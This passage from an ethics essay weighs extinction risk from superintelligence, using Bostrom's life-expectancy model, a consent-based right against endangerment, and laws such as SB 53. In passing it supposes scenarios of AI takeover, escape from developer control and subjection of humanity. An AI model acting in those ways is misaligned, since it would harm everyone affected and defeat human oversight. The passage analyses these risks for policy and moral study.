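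Several of the most quoted figures, now dated, do not separate extinction from disasters that people would survive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The RAND team thinks people would survive such a war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent.

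Hubinger's estimate from September 2026 is more useful because it covers only human extinction, though it doesn't distinguish empty extinction from replacement. Greenblatt's figures separate deaths from extinction, but only assuming a takeover has happened.

### Can a good bet violate people's rights?

Both the counting view and an appeal to people's interests can leave out everyone not yet born, and the two are easy to confuse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people now alive. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient will die before long without the operation, which might kill her or give her many more years of life.

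His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence could cure ageing and reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The launch is worthwhile by this test if the risk is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be one third. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while research makes AI safer, or value extra years less when they already have many. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop a capable system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

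In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom deliberately left out the interests of later generations. In the paper's discussion, he says he would not argue that looking only at existing people is the correct approach, though it might be one part of a better view.

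A lottery helps to show what his simplest model leaves out. Suppose it is certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Before the draw, everyone has the same life expectancy as they would if superintelligence had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected number of killings is also the same, at 7.76 billion. On Parfit's grounds the lottery is much better, because 240 million people are certain to survive and could carry on human history. Yet hardly anyone would think holding it permissible.

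The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. The heart patient decides for herself whether the extra years are worth the risk. If she refuses and the surgeon operates anyway, he wrongs her, even if her life expectancy goes up and she recovers completely. A company that launches superintelligence makes the decision for 8 billion people, most of whom it has never asked. It could violate their rights even if it judges their interests correctly.

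The relevant right would be the right not to be exposed to serious danger without consent, which is different from the right not to be killed. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. If people have this right against AI developers, a reckless launch violates it 8 billion times, whether or not anyone dies. This doesn't settle how much each violation weighs, though it presumably weighs much less than a killing.

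A right like this can't be absolute. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to the risk, and a strict right would let one person veto any new technology with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. Perhaps driving is permissible because the risk is small, most people share the benefits, and the public has some say in the rules of the road. Superintelligence might also benefit nearly everyone, but a 10 percent risk of death is not small, and nobody can opt out. These differences make a fairly strong case against launching at such a risk, though they don't settle exactly where the line should be. Tarsney's objection that any such threshold looks arbitrary still applies.

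Bostrom could answer that refusing to build superintelligence also exposes people to death without their consent. He estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. But these deaths don't generally violate rights, and a follower of Nozick would say that AI companies don't owe anyone a cure. A theorist who accepts a duty to rescue would have to weigh the deaths that delay allows against the danger of launching superintelligence.

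A one-year delay shows how far apart the approaches are. Suppose a successful superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths immediately, so waiting a year costs 62 million lives:

| What matters | Reduction in the chance of extinction needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people | More than 0.78 percentage points |
| Killings that violate rights | Any reduction |
| Happiness, including a future worth 100L | More than about 0.008 percentage points |

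The middle row shows a weakness in thinking only about rights, which would justify waiting a year and letting 62 million people die to prevent a single expected killing. A defender of side constraints might accept this, arguing that letting people die isn't killing them. But if the delay is optional, it seems perverse to give those 62 million deaths no weight.

Growiec and Prettner also weigh benefits to humans against risks, but reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. Assuming a realistic level of risk aversion, they find that the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all. That conclusion could change only if people kept gaining enough from ever greater wealth. So even an argument based purely on human interests does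 not necessarily justify taking the risk. The right against endangerment matters most when the benefits of launching the AI do outweigh the risks but some of the people at risk still refuse.

### What do laws and human rights protect?

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition has no separate category for near-extinction or extinction, so an incident of a listed type qualifies whether it kills 51 people or 8 billion.

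A law can set a minimum threshold without implying that all harms above it are equally grave. A low threshold may be sensible for a law that mainly requires companies to be open about their precautions, since many precautions against small disasters also help to prevent large ones. But such a threshold gives a company no reason to choose the safety measure that prevents extinction over one that prevents slightly more expected deaths. It may also fail to cover subjection. An AI that took control without mass injury or great damage to property would have escaped its developer's control without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

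Policy analysts sometimes treat human extinction and global catastrophic risk separately. In its assessment for the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, RAND discusses them under separate headings.

Druzin and colleagues, writing before SB 53 became law, complain that existing rules on AI deal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety instead of extinction. They mention an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the European Union's AI Act, which requires ways of shutting some systems down but doesn't directly address extinction. They argue that international law already obliges states to act:

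1. States have a positive duty under the human right to life to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies.
2. Under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse states from preventing serious and irreversible harm.
3. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally accept that the risk isn't zero.
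4. So states must regulate AI to reduce that risk.

Their argument is useful to a rights theorist because it doesn't depend on whether an AI can have duties. A government that fails to control a known danger can wrong its citizens even when a machine does the killing. The second line of argument is more open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues admit that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Vermeer rejects using the principle to shut down AI development, since people care about the benefits, but a duty to regulate wouldn't have to go that far.

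The argument about extinction depends less on the right to life than it first appears to. Living people hold that right, so it gives states about as much reason to prevent near-extinction as extinction, and it doesn't distinguish empty extinction from replacement. If extinction deserves special treatment, the reason must come from the word "irreversible" in the precautionary principle. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but humanity can recover from a disaster that leaves 80 million people alive and free. Subjection could be just as irreversible as extinction, but it needn't violate anyone's right to life. A state that wanted to prevent it would therefore have to appeal to other rights, such as a people's right to govern itself.
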